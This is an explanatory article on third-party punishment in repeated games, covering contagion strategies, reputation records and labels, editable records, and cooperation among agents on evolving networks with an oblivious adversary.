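# Third-party punishment in repeated pairwise interactions: how agents who learn of a defection later can deter it

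## Why can a cheated partner not always deter cheating alone?

Third-party punishment is a sanction that someone imposes for an offence against somebody else. In the theory of repeated games, it can keep agents honest when they deal in pairs. If an agent cheats one partner, others hear of it and treat the cheat worse in later dealings. The agents may be people, firms or computers that act for their owners. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the economic theory, gives eBay as an example. Buyer and seller often deal with each other only once, so a cheated buyer has no future purchase to withhold, but a bad rating can drive away the seller's other customers. Economists have modelled populations whose members change partners since the late 1970s. Computer scientists met the same problem in file-sharing and other systems in which machines must use their own resources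 to send each other data.

### A single exchange

Most of this work starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, where defection means taking the benefit of an exchange without paying one's own part of it. The usual scaling sets mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0. An agent's own payoff is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
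|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Agent defects** | 1 + g | 0 |

The temptation, g, is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are positive, so an agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does. Economists usually also assume that g is less than 1 + ℓ. Otherwise two agents could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating.

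*Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (Vilaça and Rodrigues, 2016) uses a different notation for machines that exchange messages. Each machine has something the other wants, such as part of a file. Sending costs 1, receiving the other's message brings a benefit β, and defection means not sending. (The paper's model also has a cost of receiving, which doesn't affect the argument here.) If both send, each gets β − 1. If only one sends, it gets −1 and the other gets β. If neither sends, both get 0.

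This is the same game in different units. Dividing every payoff by β − 1, which must be positive for the exchange to be worth having, turns mutual cooperation into 1 and lone defection into β/(β − 1). Setting 1 + g = β/(β − 1) gives g = 1/(β − 1), and ℓ has the same value. The temptation to defect, g, is therefore weaker when the ratio of benefit to cost, β, is higher. Both g and ℓ equal 1 when β = 2, and 0.01 when β = 101, as when two machines swap a short but valuable secret.

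### Repetition, and threats worth believing

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In a single exchange, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Repetition can change this, but not if everyone knows which round is the last. No punishment can follow the last round, so both agents defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect in every round. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) set out this argument in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* before looking for a way around it.

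Most models of lasting cooperation therefore have no fixed final round. They weight a payoff one round ahead by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a payoff two rounds ahead by δ², and so on. The factor can represent impatience, but Camera and Gioffré (2018), in *Beyond Grim*, interpret 1 − δ as the chance that the game ends after any given round, which is easier to picture. At δ = 0.95 that chance is 5 per cent, and the game lasts 20 rounds on average.

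If two agents meet in every round, each can cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. An agent that defects gains g now and loses 1 in each later round. With discount factor δ, the later losses total δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), so the threat deters defection whenever g ≤ δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.95, it deters gains of up to 19 times the value of one round of cooperation. The partner has no harsher punishment, because an agent can always secure 0 by defecting. Such results are called folk theorems. In the general version in Wolitzky's survey, sufficiently patient agents who observe everything can sustain almost any combination of payoffs that gives each agent more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

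A Nash equilibrium requires players' choices to be optimal only while everyone complies, so it can include empty threats, punishments that deter in theory but that nobody would want to carry out because they hurt the punisher too. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen illustrate this with a parable. A tribe hunts in a group, each extra hunter raises everyone's share of meat, and the elders decree exile for anyone who shirks. A man called Uurguu stays at home, then points out that he has as much reason as anybody to hunt tomorrow and that everyone will have less meat without him, but the tribe expels him anyway.

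He was right about the meat. In the model that follows the parable, though, members also expel anyone who fails to vote against a shirker. Each member would get only a small share of the benefit from sparing Uurguu, but would bear the full penalty for voting to spare him. Retaliation within a pair doesn't need a separate penalty for failing to punish, because once each agent expects the other to defect, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −ℓ.

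Game theorists rule out empty threats by requiring strategies to be best replies even after someone has deviated. Where agents see only their own exchanges, the usual form of this requirement is sequential equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, given its beliefs about what it has not seen, no agent can gain by deviating, whatever has happened before. Those beliefs must be the ones agents would reach if everyone followed the strategies apart from rare, independent mistakes. According to Wolitzky's survey, an agent whose partner cheats it in the first round must therefore believe that only this partner has deviated. It cannot justify cheating its next partner on the ground that the whole population has probably started cheating.

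By the one-shot-deviation principle, it is enough to check that no agent gains by departing from its strategy once and then following it again, including whatever the strategy prescribes for an agent that has deviated. This makes it manageable to rule out every possible deviation in an endless game. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove the principle for their model with a standard argument. Suppose that some plan of repeated cheating were profitable. Because agents discount future payoffs, the distant future is worth almost nothing, so a shortened plan that stops cheating after finitely many rounds would also be profitable. The last act of cheating in the shortened plan is a single departure followed by a return to the strategy. If no such departure is profitable, the agent loses nothing by dropping it. The same applies to the act before it, and so on until no cheating remains, which contradicts the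 assumption that the plan was profitable.

### When partners rarely meet again

Now let the two agents meet in any later round only with probability p. The victim remembers, and defects whenever they do meet. The offender still gains g at once, but in each later round it loses 1 only with probability p, so its expected discounted loss shrinks to pδ/(1 − δ). The victim alone can deter the defection when

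g ≤ pδ/(1 − δ).

With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.95, the limit is 0.19. This value of p is roughly right for someone in a population of a hundred who meets one random partner per round. The victim is as unforgiving as before, but it has only about a 16 per cent chance of meeting the cheater again before the game ends.

If every future partner learned of the defection at once and punished it in the same way, the offender would lose 1 in every later round, and the limit would return to 19. In the message notation, the victim alone can protect exchanges only if the benefit is at least 6.3 times the cost of sending, while an instantly informed population can protect them at ratios as low as about 1.05. For a temptation of g = 1, retaliation by the victim alone works only if the game lasts at least 101 rounds on average, compared with two rounds when everyone is informed.

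Third-party punishment is meant to close that hundredfold gap, and how much it closes depends on how many of the offender's future partners hear of the defection and how soon. If only a tenth of them hear, the limit is 1.9. If all of them hear after a delay of ten rounds, the limit is 11.4. With a delay of about ninety rounds, it falls to 0.19, which is no better than the victim could have managed alone.

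Wolitzky points out that when everyone sees everything, the patience needed to support cooperation is the same for any number of agents. Retaliation within pairs, however, needs (1 − δ)N to be small, where N is the size of the population, and in the example it is about 5. Third parties may add no deterrence if an agent can cheat all its partners at once. Bernheim and Whinston first obtained this result for firms competing in several markets, and Wolitzky's survey applies it to networks. Suppose that an agent deals with m partners in every round, on identical terms and in full view. If defecting against one partner could end all m relationships, an agent that expects to lose them all will defect against all m partners at once. It gains mg immediately and loses m in each later round, so the condition for cooperation is again g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), as for one isolated pair. Third parties matter in the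 example because the offender can cheat only one partner at a time but can be punished by everyone it meets afterwards.

Nava (2015), in *Repeated Games and Networks*, credits early studies by Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison with showing that collective punishment can sustain full cooperation where punishment within pairs would fail. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that this works even when agents cannot recognise one another, with punishment taking the form of defection that spreads from partner to partner.

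Later work suggests that agents need more to sustain cooperation than earlier results implied. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, assume that agents recognise their partners but seldom meet the same one twice, and that each agent has a small chance of being a type that never cooperates. Cooperation then fails if agents cannot talk, and returns once matched partners can. But a victim may prefer to keep quiet and cheat in turn. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, find that if the community shuns offenders permanently, this temptation is so strong that no relationship can support more cooperation than the two partners could have enforced by themselves. In the example, that would mean a return to 0.19, however fast news could travel. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*,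 show for one class of equilibria that when agents observe each other's actions with error, more noise or a larger temptation to cheat reduces welfare faster under community enforcement than in a fixed partnership.

### Meetings without known odds

The probability p is a simplification that suits a population that a random process shuffles every round and whose agents know the odds. Phones that move in and out of radio range don't meet with known probabilities, so Vilaça and Rodrigues instead use an evolving graph, which is a sequence of networks, one per round. Two agents linked in the network for round 5 can exchange messages in that round. To model meetings that depend on outside causes, a hypothetical adversary chooses the whole sequence before play begins, regardless of what the agents do. Before sending anything in a round, each agent knows its current neighbours, but it may know little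 about the rest of the network and nothing definite about later rounds.

The order of meetings matters, and a single map of acquaintances does not show it. Suppose that Ana meets Ben in round 1, Ben meets Carla in round 2, and Carla meets Ana in round 3. If Ana cheats Ben, he can warn Carla before she meets Ana. If the first two rounds were swapped, Ben would meet Carla before he had anything to report.

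Agents who have no probabilities for the networks they might be in cannot average over them. Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore require more than a sequential equilibrium. They also require that no agent can gain by deviating on any evolving graph the agents think possible, with each graph considered separately. This is called an oblivious-adversary equilibrium here.

The victim also counts as someone who can punish a defection. If Ana cheats Ben and they meet again in round 4, Ben can punish her then without having to hear about the defection from anyone else. Retaliation within a pair is therefore a special case of the general problem, and an easy one if the second meeting comes soon. The more interesting cases are those where the victim does not meet the defector again soon enough to deter cheating.

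Such cases arise even among agents who stay together for some time. Camera and Gioffré (2024), in *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, study pairs that stay together for a fixed number of rounds before a random reshuffle, much as consultants move between project teams. If partnerships last five rounds, δ = 0.95, and a cheated partner withdraws cooperation until the reshuffle, the offender loses about 3.5 for a defection in round 1, 0.95 for one in round 4, and nothing for one in round 5.

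The lack of a deterrent in round 5 also undermines cooperation in earlier rounds. If both partners expect defection in round 5 anyway, withdrawing cooperation then cannot punish a defection in round 4, and the partnership unravels from the end, as in a game with a known last round. Camera and Gioffré deter defection in round 5 with a sanction that extends into later partnerships. Once that sanction secures the last round, a partner's own retaliation can help deter defection in the earlier ones.

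## How much must the punishers know about the past?

Later partners can punish an offender only if they know something about what happened before. Most work on how much they need to know assumes that agents are randomly re-paired every round, with every pairing equally likely. In the setting with the least information, agents see only their own exchanges and cannot tell one partner from another. Settings with more information let agents identify their partners, and some also let them communicate or attach a record to each agent that carries over to later pairings.

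### No names and no records

Agents who cannot recognise a cheat can still punish by treating everyone worse. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this can be enough to sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. Each agent cooperates until it sees a defection in its own exchanges, and from then on defects against everyone it meets. A single defection therefore starts a contagion, in which the victim defects against its later partners and they defect against theirs, until nobody cooperates. An agent is called infected once it has defected or met a defection, and healthy until then.

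Camera and Gioffré (2014) note in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that if k of N agents are infected, an infected agent meets a healthy one with probability (N − k)/(N − 1), and that the number of infected agents can at most double in a round. Suppose that Ana defects against Ben in round 1, in a population of eight. From round 2 on, both are infected and defect against whomever they meet. With probability 1/7 they meet each other in round 2 and infect nobody. Otherwise each infects a new partner, bringing the number of infected agents to four. If four are infected at the start of round 3, six are infected by the end of it in 69 per cent of cases, all eight in 23 per cent, and the same four in the rest.

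| Round | Infected agents at the start (average) | Chance that Ana's partner still cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 61% |
| 4 | 5.9 | 30% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 8% |

The punishment barely affects Ana in round 2, but by round 5 she has almost nobody left to exploit. She can exploit each healthy agent only once, because the exchange infects it. As Camera and Gioffré point out, she can therefore expect to meet only a finite number of cooperators, however long the game lasts. In this example she meets 2.9 on average, including Ben. At δ = 0.95, if she keeps defecting, contagion deters temptations (g) of up to about 6.4. Ben alone could deter temptations of up to 2.7, and only if he could recognise her, while an instantly informed population could deter temptations of up to 19.

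Contagion also works well in large populations. Wolitzky notes that it deters defection whenever (1 − δ) log N is small, because the number of infected agents at first grows exponentially. Retaliation within pairs requires (1 − δ)N to be small, which is far harder to satisfy in a population of thousands.

This establishes only a Nash equilibrium, so the threat may not be credible. In *Lecture 16*, a set of university slides on the early models, Pei (2023) explains why Ben might not carry it out. Ben knows that at most one other agent is infected. If he keeps cooperating, he slows the contagion and leaves more cooperators for him to meet later.

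With four agents, it is possible to work out his choice by hand. After round 1 he believes that he and Ana are infected and that Carla and Dev are healthy. With probability 1/3 he meets Ana again in round 2. She defects, so defecting too saves him ℓ, and his choice affects nobody else. With probability 2/3 he meets Carla or Dev. Defecting then earns him an extra g at once, but Ana infects the other one in the same round, so from round 3 everyone defects and he earns nothing more. If he cooperates instead, his partner stays healthy for another round, and he has a 1/3 chance of meeting that partner in round 3 and taking 1 + g. Defecting in round 2 is therefore at least as good if

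ℓ/3 + (2/3)[g − δ(1 + g)/3] ≥ 0.

With g = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, this requires ℓ to be at least about 0.50. If ℓ is only 0.1, Ben does better by acting as if nothing had happened, so the threat meant to deter Ana is not credible.

To deal with this, Kandori assumes that ℓ is large enough for the given g and N. Contagion is then a sequential equilibrium if agents are patient. The required ℓ grows with the population because, just after the first defection, ℓ matters to Ben only if he meets Ana again, which has probability 1/(N − 1). Pei remarks that in a large population ℓ would have to be implausibly large.

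### A milder contagion

The punishment is too harsh in Ben's case. A temptation of 0.1 needs only a small deterrent, but unlimited contagion destroys all future cooperation, and Ben doesn't want to help destroy it. Ellison therefore weakened the punishment. At the end of each round everyone sees the same random number, and if it exceeds a threshold, all agents forget the past and cooperate again. This amnesty makes it more tempting to start a contagion and less tempting to hold one back, so the probability of amnesty must be chosen so that agents don't want to do either.

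Pei's slides give the proof. An extra infected agent harms Ben only if it infects somebody whom he later meets and whom the others would not have infected by then. The more agents are already infected, the fewer such people are left, and the less harm one more infected agent does. If agents are sufficiently patient, Ellison can set the chance of amnesty, whatever g, ℓ and N are, so that an agent in a fully healthy population is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An infected agent knows that at least one other is infected too, so spreading the contagion harms that agent less, and defecting is the better choice.

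In the group of four with g = ℓ = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, Ana is indifferent about cheating Ben when the chance of amnesty after each round is 78 per cent. Ben is willing to spread the contagion if that chance is at least 57 per cent. Any chance between 57 and 78 per cent sustains cooperation, which unlimited contagion could not do here.

Ellison also showed how to do without the public random number. The agents treat one long game as several separate games played in rotation. With 20 games, rounds 1, 21, 41 and so on form one game, rounds 2, 22, 42 and so on form another, and a defection in one has no effect on the rest. If Ben is cheated in round 1 and nothing else goes wrong, he defects in rounds 21, 41 and 61 and cooperates in between. Each game is played only once every 20 rounds, so its discount factor is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which weakens the punishment much as an amnesty would. In the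 group of four, any number of games from 18 to 30 works. Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable, which seems fair. Their value is as proof that cooperation doesn't strictly require names, records or a particular ℓ.

The amnesty also helps when players defect by mistake. In Kandori's version, one mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. With amnesties, cooperation restarts after a limited time, so mistakes do little harm if they are independent and rare in the population as a whole. This result holds as the error rate shrinks with the population size N fixed, but Wolitzky points out that it no longer applies if the population grows while the expected number of mistakes per round stays the same.

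### When punishing is costly at once

In the prisoner's dilemma, an infected agent gains immediately by defecting. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, study games in which an infected agent need not. In their main example, sellers choose high or low effort while buyers choose an expensive or a cheap product. If the buyer chooses the expensive product, high effort gives each of them 2, while low effort gives the seller 3 and the buyer −1. If the buyer chooses the cheap product, high effort gives the seller −1 and the buyer 1, while low effort gives both 0. Sellers always gain by choosing low effort, but buyers prefer the cheap product only if they expect low effort.

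In a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, a buyer whose seller shirks in round 1 has reason to think that this seller is the only one who shirked. In round 2 she expects 1.7 from the expensive product and 0.9 from the cheap one. Buying the cheap one would also turn another seller into a shirker, which can only hurt her later. She therefore has no immediate or future benefit from punishing, so ordinary contagion never starts, however patient everyone is.

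Deb and González-Díaz solve this by making buyers wait before they punish. The game opens with a long phase in which sellers work hard, and a buyer who meets a shirker keeps buying the expensive product. In the second phase, all sellers shirk. Buyers who met a shirker in the first phase now switch to the cheap product, while the others still buy the expensive one. After that, hard work and expensive purchases resume for good unless somebody has deviated. By the time a cheated buyer has to punish, she believes that the shirker has been shirking since round 1 and has cheated nearly all the other buyers too. She switches because she expects them to do the same.

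An unlucky buyer may have met the same shirker in every round of the first phase, in which case she knows that nobody else has seen anything. Even she has a reason to switch in the second phase, because every seller is shirking by then, which makes the cheap product the better buy. The shirker, who doesn't know that his victims were all the same person, will keep shirking, so the contagion will spread later whatever she does.

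If the community is above a minimum size and its members are patient enough, these strategies sustain nearly efficient trade in the example and comparable outcomes in a wide class of games. Unlike Ellison's strategies, they do not need to be adjusted to the exact discount factor. But they rely on a peculiar belief, since a buyer who first meets a shirker in round 300 must be certain that the shirking began in round 1. Sequential equilibrium allows this belief because the theorist may choose which mistakes to treat as overwhelmingly less likely than others, but an actual buyer might well think that this seller had only just started to shirk.

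### A few agents who never cooperate

Contagion is more vulnerable to a player who always defects than to occasional mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote Ellison's own warning that contagion would fail if one player were "crazy" in this way. An amnesty doesn't help, because such a player restarts the contagion as soon as the amnesty ends.

No strategy solves the problem while agents remain anonymous. Wolitzky explains why with an argument from another paper by the same pair. Suppose that each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a "bad type" who always defects. In a population of 10,000 there will be about 100 bad types, give or take 10. If a rational agent defects in every round, the others see what they would see with one more bad type. But 100 and 101 bad types are almost equally likely, so the deviation hardly changes how the population behaves. The agent gains by defecting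 and loses almost nothing. Since this applies to every rational agent, almost nobody cooperates in any equilibrium of a large enough population, even if agents are extremely patient.

Agents who can identify their partners can punish a defector and leave others alone, but without communication they have no quick way to tell others who defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that identification without communication is not enough to sustain cooperation when some agents are bad types and partners seldom meet again. Average payoffs fall towards those of universal defection as (1 − δ)N grows.

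The proof relies on counting bits of information. An agent who can only cooperate or defect conveys at most one bit to its partner in each round, while keeping track of N individuals takes a number of bits proportional to N. Let ε be the chance that an agent is a bad type, here less than one half. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when an agent observes k bits, any one individual's type can change the probability of any pattern in those observations by at most √(k/(Nε)) on average. With a million agents, ε = 0.01 and 20 rounds of observation, which is the average length of the game at δ = 0.95, the limit is 4.5 percentage points. An agent's treatment of its partners can therefore depend only weakly on a typical individual's conduct, so the threat of punishment deters very little.

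Letting agents talk to each other removes the bottleneck. In the simplest scheme, every agent keeps a blacklist of those it believes have defected against a rational agent. Partners compare blacklists before they act, and agents defect only against those on their own list. If the number of agents who know of a defection doubles every round, the news reaches a million agents in about 20 rounds, so cooperation becomes possible when (1 − δ) log N is small. This is the same order of patience that contagion requires without bad types. Under contagion, the population already learns quickly that somebody has defected, and talking lets agents learn who it was.

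Sugaya and Wolitzky prove, however, that brief conversations are not enough. Cooperation requires the number of possible messages to grow exponentially with N, which is equivalent to giving a yes or no about each member of a sizeable part of the population. The blacklist scheme is also only an approximate equilibrium, because it fails in the unlikely event that a large share of agents are bad types. In the paper's exact equilibrium, agents cooperate only after they have learned through conversation that enough of the others are rational. Victims must also want to tell the truth. Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this problem in their model, but it is harder to solve in others.

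A few extra observations can't replace gossip in sustaining cooperation. According to Wolitzky, cooperation still fails if each agent also sees the latest actions of, say, ten people drawn at random, because ten is a negligible fraction of a large population. The exception is information about the person the agent is about to deal with.

### Why a punisher can look like a defector

If each agent carries a record that its next partner can read, nobody has to keep track of the whole population, and cooperation becomes possible even among infinitely many agents. Cooperation then depends on what the record contains. The obvious choice is what economists call a first-order record, which lists only the agent's own past actions. It resembles a seller's rating that depends only on the quality of what the seller delivered.

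Such a record does not distinguish a deserved punishment from an unprovoked defection. Suppose Carla meets Ana, sees a defection on Ana's record, and defects to punish her. Carla's record now contains a defection too, and her next partner cannot tell that it was deserved. If the partner punishes Carla, she suffers for having punished Ana. If the partner follows a rule of letting such defections pass, the same rule would have let Ana's original defection go unpunished, since the two entries look the same.

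How bad this is depends on g and ℓ. Let R be the value of the better treatment an agent later receives for having "cooperated" rather than "defected" on its record. Agents will cooperate with a cooperator only if R is at least g. They will defect against a defector only if R is at most ℓ, since otherwise they would cooperate to keep their record clean. A first-order record gives the same R in both cases, so agents can cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors only if g ≤ ℓ. Wolitzky reports that if g exceeds ℓ, then for any first-order record and any discount factor, permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every agent would lose by deviating.

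A little context solves this problem. Kandori's second main result shows that if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome with suitable rules for revising the labels. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995) developed a similar idea called status levels. Wolitzky gives a simple version for the prisoner's dilemma with two labels. An agent is Good as long as each of its past exchanges ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and Bad forever after any other outcome. Two Good agents cooperate, and in every other pairing both agents defect.

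When Ana cheats Ben, the outcome is one-sided and she becomes Bad. Carla, who is Good, meets her later and both defect. Mutual defection leaves Carla Good. If Carla cooperated instead, she would lose ℓ and become Bad herself, so she is better off punishing Ana. Ana gains g once and then earns 0 for the rest of the game. At δ = 0.95 the limit on g is therefore 19, the same as for an instantly informed population, even though players here know only their current partner's label.

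The rule is unfair to Ben, who also becomes Bad because his exchange with Ana was one-sided. This does no harm in an equilibrium where nobody cheats, but it would in practice. A rule that marks only those who defect against a cooperating partner would spare him, and Carla would still punish Ana to avoid losing ℓ by cooperating with a defector. Models of "standing", which are common in evolutionary biology, can also take the partner's label into account, so that defecting against someone in bad standing does not damage one's own standing. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, whose work the survey summarises, prove that records of both partners' actions can sustain cooperation even when agents sometimes act or record wrongly, provided that errors are rare and agents live long.

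### What records of actions alone can support

Context is not always available, so much of the later work is about how much cooperation first-order records can support when g is below ℓ. For that case, Takahashi (2010) gave each agent its partner's complete list of past actions and found a strict equilibrium with full cooperation. This equilibrium relies on Ellison's device of interleaved games to bring R between g and ℓ. For g ≥ ℓ, Takahashi could support cooperation only through equilibria in which agents are indifferent between their actions yet choose in exactly the way that deters others from defecting. Wolitzky regards even the strict equilibrium as fragile, because with occasional errors the population drifts to mutual defection. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky required cooperation to survive small errors in a population with births and deaths, and obtained a stricter condition than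 g < ℓ.

Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, test these ideas by adding a small fraction of agents committed to fixed strategies, which need not be constant defection. Everyone else is very patient and sees a small random sample of the partner's past actions. Some agents are now more prone to defect than others, so a partner with defections on record is more likely to defect again. If g exceeds ℓ, defecting is most tempting against partners who are likely to cooperate, which means those with clean records. An agent who always defects is then treated better than one who cooperates, so cooperation collapses.

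If g is below ℓ and agents see at least two past actions, cooperation survives in essentially one way. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections by their partner and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, the uncommitted agents defect with a probability that balances the immediate gain against the damage to their own record. If agents see only a single action, g must also be at most 1, because a constant defector would otherwise profit too much from partners who cooperate despite seeing a defection.

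Heller and Mohlin find that letting agents also see what the partner's earlier opponents did changes the condition for cooperation but does not always relax it. Cooperation then requires g < (1 + ℓ)/2. Defecting against a cooperator lowers the victim's payoff from 1 to −ℓ, a loss of 1 + ℓ, so the defector's gain, g, must be less than half the victim's loss.

The factor of one half is easiest to see when outsiders can tell that an exchange went wrong but not whose fault it was. To deter a defection that gains the offender g, future partners must respond with at least g/(1 + ℓ) defections on average, because each one lowers the offender's payoff by 1 + ℓ. But the same conflict also appears on the victim's record and provokes as many defections against the victim. If g/(1 + ℓ) exceeds one half, each conflict leads on average to more than one new conflict, and defection spreads through the population.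 When observers see both agents' actions, the same limit applies for a different reason. If deterrence is strong, most defections are justified, so someone who defected against a cooperator is probably an ordinary agent who had seen something bad about that partner. Observers then become more wary of people who defected against defectors, and punishing a defector damages the punisher's own reputation.

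Cooperation survives in every prisoner's dilemma if observers see only how the partner treated opponents who cooperated. Because this record omits how the partner treated defectors, it hides justified defections. The message exchange of Vilaça and Rodrigues shows how much the choice of record can matter. In that exchange, g and ℓ both equal 1/(β − 1), where β is the benefit-to-cost ratio.

| What agents see of a partner's past (at least two exchanges) | Cooperation survives a few committed agents if | In the message exchange |
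|---|---|---|
| The partner's own actions | g < ℓ | borderline for every β |
| Whether there was a conflict | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 | β > 2 |
| Both agents' actions | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 | β > 2 |
| The partner's actions towards cooperators | always | every β above 1 |

Heller and Mohlin's negative result does not apply when g exactly equals ℓ, and they cite Dilmé (2016) on that case. Any small change to either value would break the equality, so a designer would be unwise to rely on it.

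Less detail also helps in credit records. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see a borrower's last T rounds. A default T rounds old is about to disappear from the record, so lenders will lend to that borrower anyway. The record is then effectively T − 1 rounds long, and the same reasoning repeats until the record has no effect. Lending recovers if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at any point in the last T rounds.

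Another option is to change the punishment instead of the record. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky find that first-order records again suffice for cooperation if agents can walk away from an exchange and both then receive a payoff between 0 and 1. Nobody who expects a partner to cooperate is tempted to leave, so leaving never looks like exploitation. A buyer who declines to deal with a badly rated seller is walking away in roughly this sense, but a machine that accepts a message and sends nothing back is not.

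### When agents can edit their own records

All these results assume that agents cannot alter their own records. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, drops that assumption. His agents can erase or add entries before they meet the next partner, much as firms persuade customers to delete bad reviews or write good ones. Partners see only the edited record and do not know how long its owner has been active. If agents can erase entries, then in every equilibrium those who expect to live long enough almost never cooperate.

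This is because an agent who can erase entries from its record can always defect, delete the new entry, and face its next partner with the old record. The value of its future can therefore never fall, and cooperation is worthwhile only if it makes that value rise. Suppose that g = ℓ = 1 and that the agent weights a payoff one round later by at most 0.95. Each act of cooperation lowers its current payoff by 1, so it must add at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05, to the value of the future. But with a maximum payoff of 2 per round, that value can never exceed 40. It can therefore rise by that much only 38 times on average, however long the agent lives. An agent with an expected life of 1,000 rounds would cooperate in fewer than 4 per cent of them.

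The ability to add entries has a similar effect if the record is noisy. An agent can give itself today any record it could have tomorrow, so the value of its future can never rise, and only the threat of a fall in that value could make it cooperate. With noisy entries, even an agent that cooperates must expect the value to fall somewhat, and this too can happen only a limited number of times. If entries are exact, full cooperation is still possible, because a defection stays on the record whatever the agent adds.

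Agents with very short lives don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to lose. For lives of intermediate length, Pei finds that accurate enough entries allow some cooperation, but not full cooperation. If agents can only erase, this partial cooperation requires g to be greater than ℓ. Erasure does the most damage when g is less than ℓ, which is where unedited records of actions work best. Permanent defection is then the only outcome that survives slight private differences in payoffs.

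## Who can punish a given defection when the network keeps changing?

With a label or a record, any later partner can look up what an agent has done. Many computer networks have neither, so other agents learn of a defection only through the messages that agents send each other. Whether anyone can punish Ana for cheating Ben then depends on whom Ben meets next, whom those agents meet, and when each of them deals with Ana. Vilaça and Rodrigues define this condition precisely, using their model of a changing network.

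### A network fixed in advance

In each round, linked agents act simultaneously and learn what their partners did only when the round ends. An agent has three basic options towards each partner: it can cooperate by sending the content the partner wants and any news about other agents, defect by sending nothing, or punish, for instance by sending garbage of the same size as the content. News therefore moves one link per round, and a defector withholds its news as well as its content.

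Links are private, so if Ana meets Ben and Carla in the same round, she can cheat Ben and cooperate with Carla without Carla noticing.

The idea of an adversary that chooses the network comes from distributed computing. In *Distributed Computation in Dynamic Networks*, Kuhn, Lynch and Oshman gave the adversary more power than it has here, since theirs sees the internal state of every machine before it chooses the links for the next round. If the machines pass around a single token, this adversary can keep it from reaching every machine, even if the network is connected in every round. It gives the holder only one link, and once the token has crossed that link, it gives the new holder only the link back.

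News is harder to stop than a token because agents can copy it. Kuhn and colleagues show that if a network of n machines is connected in every round, a message that every machine repeats reaches them all within n − 1 rounds. Without that guarantee, an adversary that could see who had heard of an offence could keep those agents away from the offender. Vilaça and Rodrigues rule this out by fixing all meetings before play begins, so Ana's choice in round 1 can change what others know but not whom they meet. This assumption suits phones whose owners move about for their own reasons better than it suits a file-sharing system whose users choose their partners.

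An agent may know only its current neighbours, how many agents there are, and what it has observed so far. Suppose there are four agents, and Ana is linked to Carla and Dev but not to Ben. She cannot tell which of the other three pairs are linked, so eight networks look the same to her. With ten agents, she could not observe 36 of the pairs, and about 69 billion networks would look the same.

The adversary can choose only evolving graphs from a set called G*. All agents know G*, and all know that the others know it. For an overlay, a network of links that software maintains on top of the internet, G* might contain only graphs that are connected in every round. For phones in radio range of each other, it would have to include many graphs that are not.

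### One test for every possible network

Suppose G* contains two graphs. In both, Ana meets Ben in round 1 and Carla in round 3, but Ben meets Carla in round 2 only in the first graph. If Ana cheats Ben, Carla hears of it only in the first graph, and she then sends Ana garbage instead of content worth 3. Cheating saves Ana 1, the effort of sending content to Ben. At δ = 0.95, Carla's punishment loses her 3 × 0.95², or about 2.7. If Ana gives the two graphs equal odds, she expects to lose about 1.35, so she does not cheat Ben. If she thinks the first graph has less than a 37 per cent chance, she cheats him.

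Such a calculation requires probabilities. In his doctoral thesis, *Sustaining Cooperation in Dependable Systems*, Vilaça (2016) doubts that agents in these systems know them. His example is BAR Gossip, a protocol for spreading data through an overlay. Its users know that the overlay stays connected. The overlay's links come from a pseudo-random generator, so they probably look roughly random, but users do not know the exact distribution.

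This is why the oblivious-adversary equilibrium does without odds. Write U(σ | G, I) for the discounted payoff that an agent expects from following the strategies σ, given the evolving graph G and its own observations I. The strategies form such an equilibrium if

U(σ | G, I) ≥ U(σ′ | G, I)

for every agent, every graph G in G*, all observations I that the agent could have made on G, and every σ′ in which that agent alone changes its strategy. In the example the inequality fails. On the second graph Ana gains 1 and loses nothing, and it makes no difference how unlikely that graph is.

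The test deliberately favors the tempted agent. The recommended strategies can use only what agents have actually seen, while the tempted agent may choose a deviation to fit the graph, as if she knew every future meeting. Strategies that pass will therefore deter Ana whatever she knows or guesses about the future, which is useful to a designer who doesn't know what she believes. Strategies that fail may still deter an agent who knows less. For example, if the second graph had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the threat would still deter Ana if she knew only the odds.

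Agents still need beliefs about what others have done, and these beliefs must follow the same rule about rare, independent mistakes as in a sequential equilibrium. If G* contains only one graph, the concept is the same as sequential equilibrium. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that if an agent's own deviations can explain everything it has seen, it must believe that no one else has deviated. So after cheating Ben, Ana must expect him to follow his strategy and report it, and Carla to follow hers.

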